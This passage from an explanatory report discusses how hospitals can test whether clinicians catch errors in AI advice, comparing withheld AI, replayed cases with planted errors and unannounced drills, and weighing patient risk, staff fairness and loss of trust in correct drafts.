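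Withholding the advice in some cases tests whether people can still do the work alone. The Polish colonoscopy study used days without AI in this way. A hospital would need nearly 700 cases with known answers from each period it compares to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 90% to 85%.

Withholding the AI can also harm patients if the AI is good. Judging by the Swedish mammography trial, withholding it from 1,000 women could miss one or two cancers. The hospital can avoid most of this harm by showing the AI's answer before the radiologist files the report. The test then becomes one where radiologists decide first on randomly chosen cases. Full withholding is easier to justify where nobody has shown that the AI helps.

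A third option is to have staff replay old cases with known answers, including some that the AI got wrong. No patient is at risk, and the hospital doesn't have to invent realistic errors. The hospital can also show the wrong advice to half the staff, chosen at random, and no advice to the rest. If 85% are right without the advice and 70% with it, the advice misled about 15 in every 100. Hunter and colleagues' definition requires this comparison, but their drill leaves it out. Replaying 20 cases at three minutes each takes an hour.

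Replay's weakness is that people know they are being tested and errors are much more common than usual. Evans and colleagues' results suggest that people will do better in such a session than at work. Mixing old cases into the normal queue would be more realistic, but the hospital would have to keep the resulting reports out of patients' records. For email, *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (2026) recommends testing AI messaging tools in an environment isolated from live patient records. Such an environment could also be used for replay.

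Blind tests of this kind are already routine in US clinical laboratories. Staff there must process samples whose results only the inspectors know, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), which proposes similar tests of human review at AI companies.

### Is it fair to test staff with false advice?

Drills need only partial secrecy. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that TIP monitored them, but not which bags it would alter. A hospital could likewise tell staff that drills will happen, what it will record and who will see the results, without revealing the dates. Getting consent from patients is harder, and a doctor who receives a false draft may reply late to a real patient who never agreed to take part. Using a fictional patient's message avoids this problem but takes a few minutes of the doctor's time.

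Even if the email is blocked, a doctor may believe the false claim and repeat it to another patient on the phone. The software therefore has to correct the error and restore the original draft as soon as the doctor responds. An unannounced drill would be very hard to justify in an emergency department, where a doctor may act on advice before anyone can intervene.

The airport research reveals another danger: a screener who raises an alarm and learns that the item wasn't fictional may assume that the bag is safe. A doctor who reports an error and learns that it wasn't a drill might similarly conclude that the draft was right. Staff have to understand that an error that wasn't planted as a drill may be real.

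Staff may also resent a tool that their employer has set up to make errors. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make people anxious, or drive them to AI tools that nobody monitors. Using the results to punish individuals would make these problems worse, and with 20 planted errors the results are too imprecise to justify it. Hunter and colleagues' plan, which starts with a warning and escalates to a course, could send careful doctors for retraining because of bad luck. It would be fairer to give individuals private feedback and use team results to decide whether to change the software, the caseload or the training.

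Finally, drills could make people distrust good advice. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people created diagrams with an AI that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the AI less. Drills need far lower error rates than these, so planting an error in one case in 100 may reduce use only slightly. A hospital can check by also recording how often staff reject or needlessly change drafts it knows are correct. If staff catch 85% of errors, up from 70%, and still reject only 2% of correct drafts, the drills are helping. If they start rejecting 10% of correct drafts, they may only have learned to distrust the AI.
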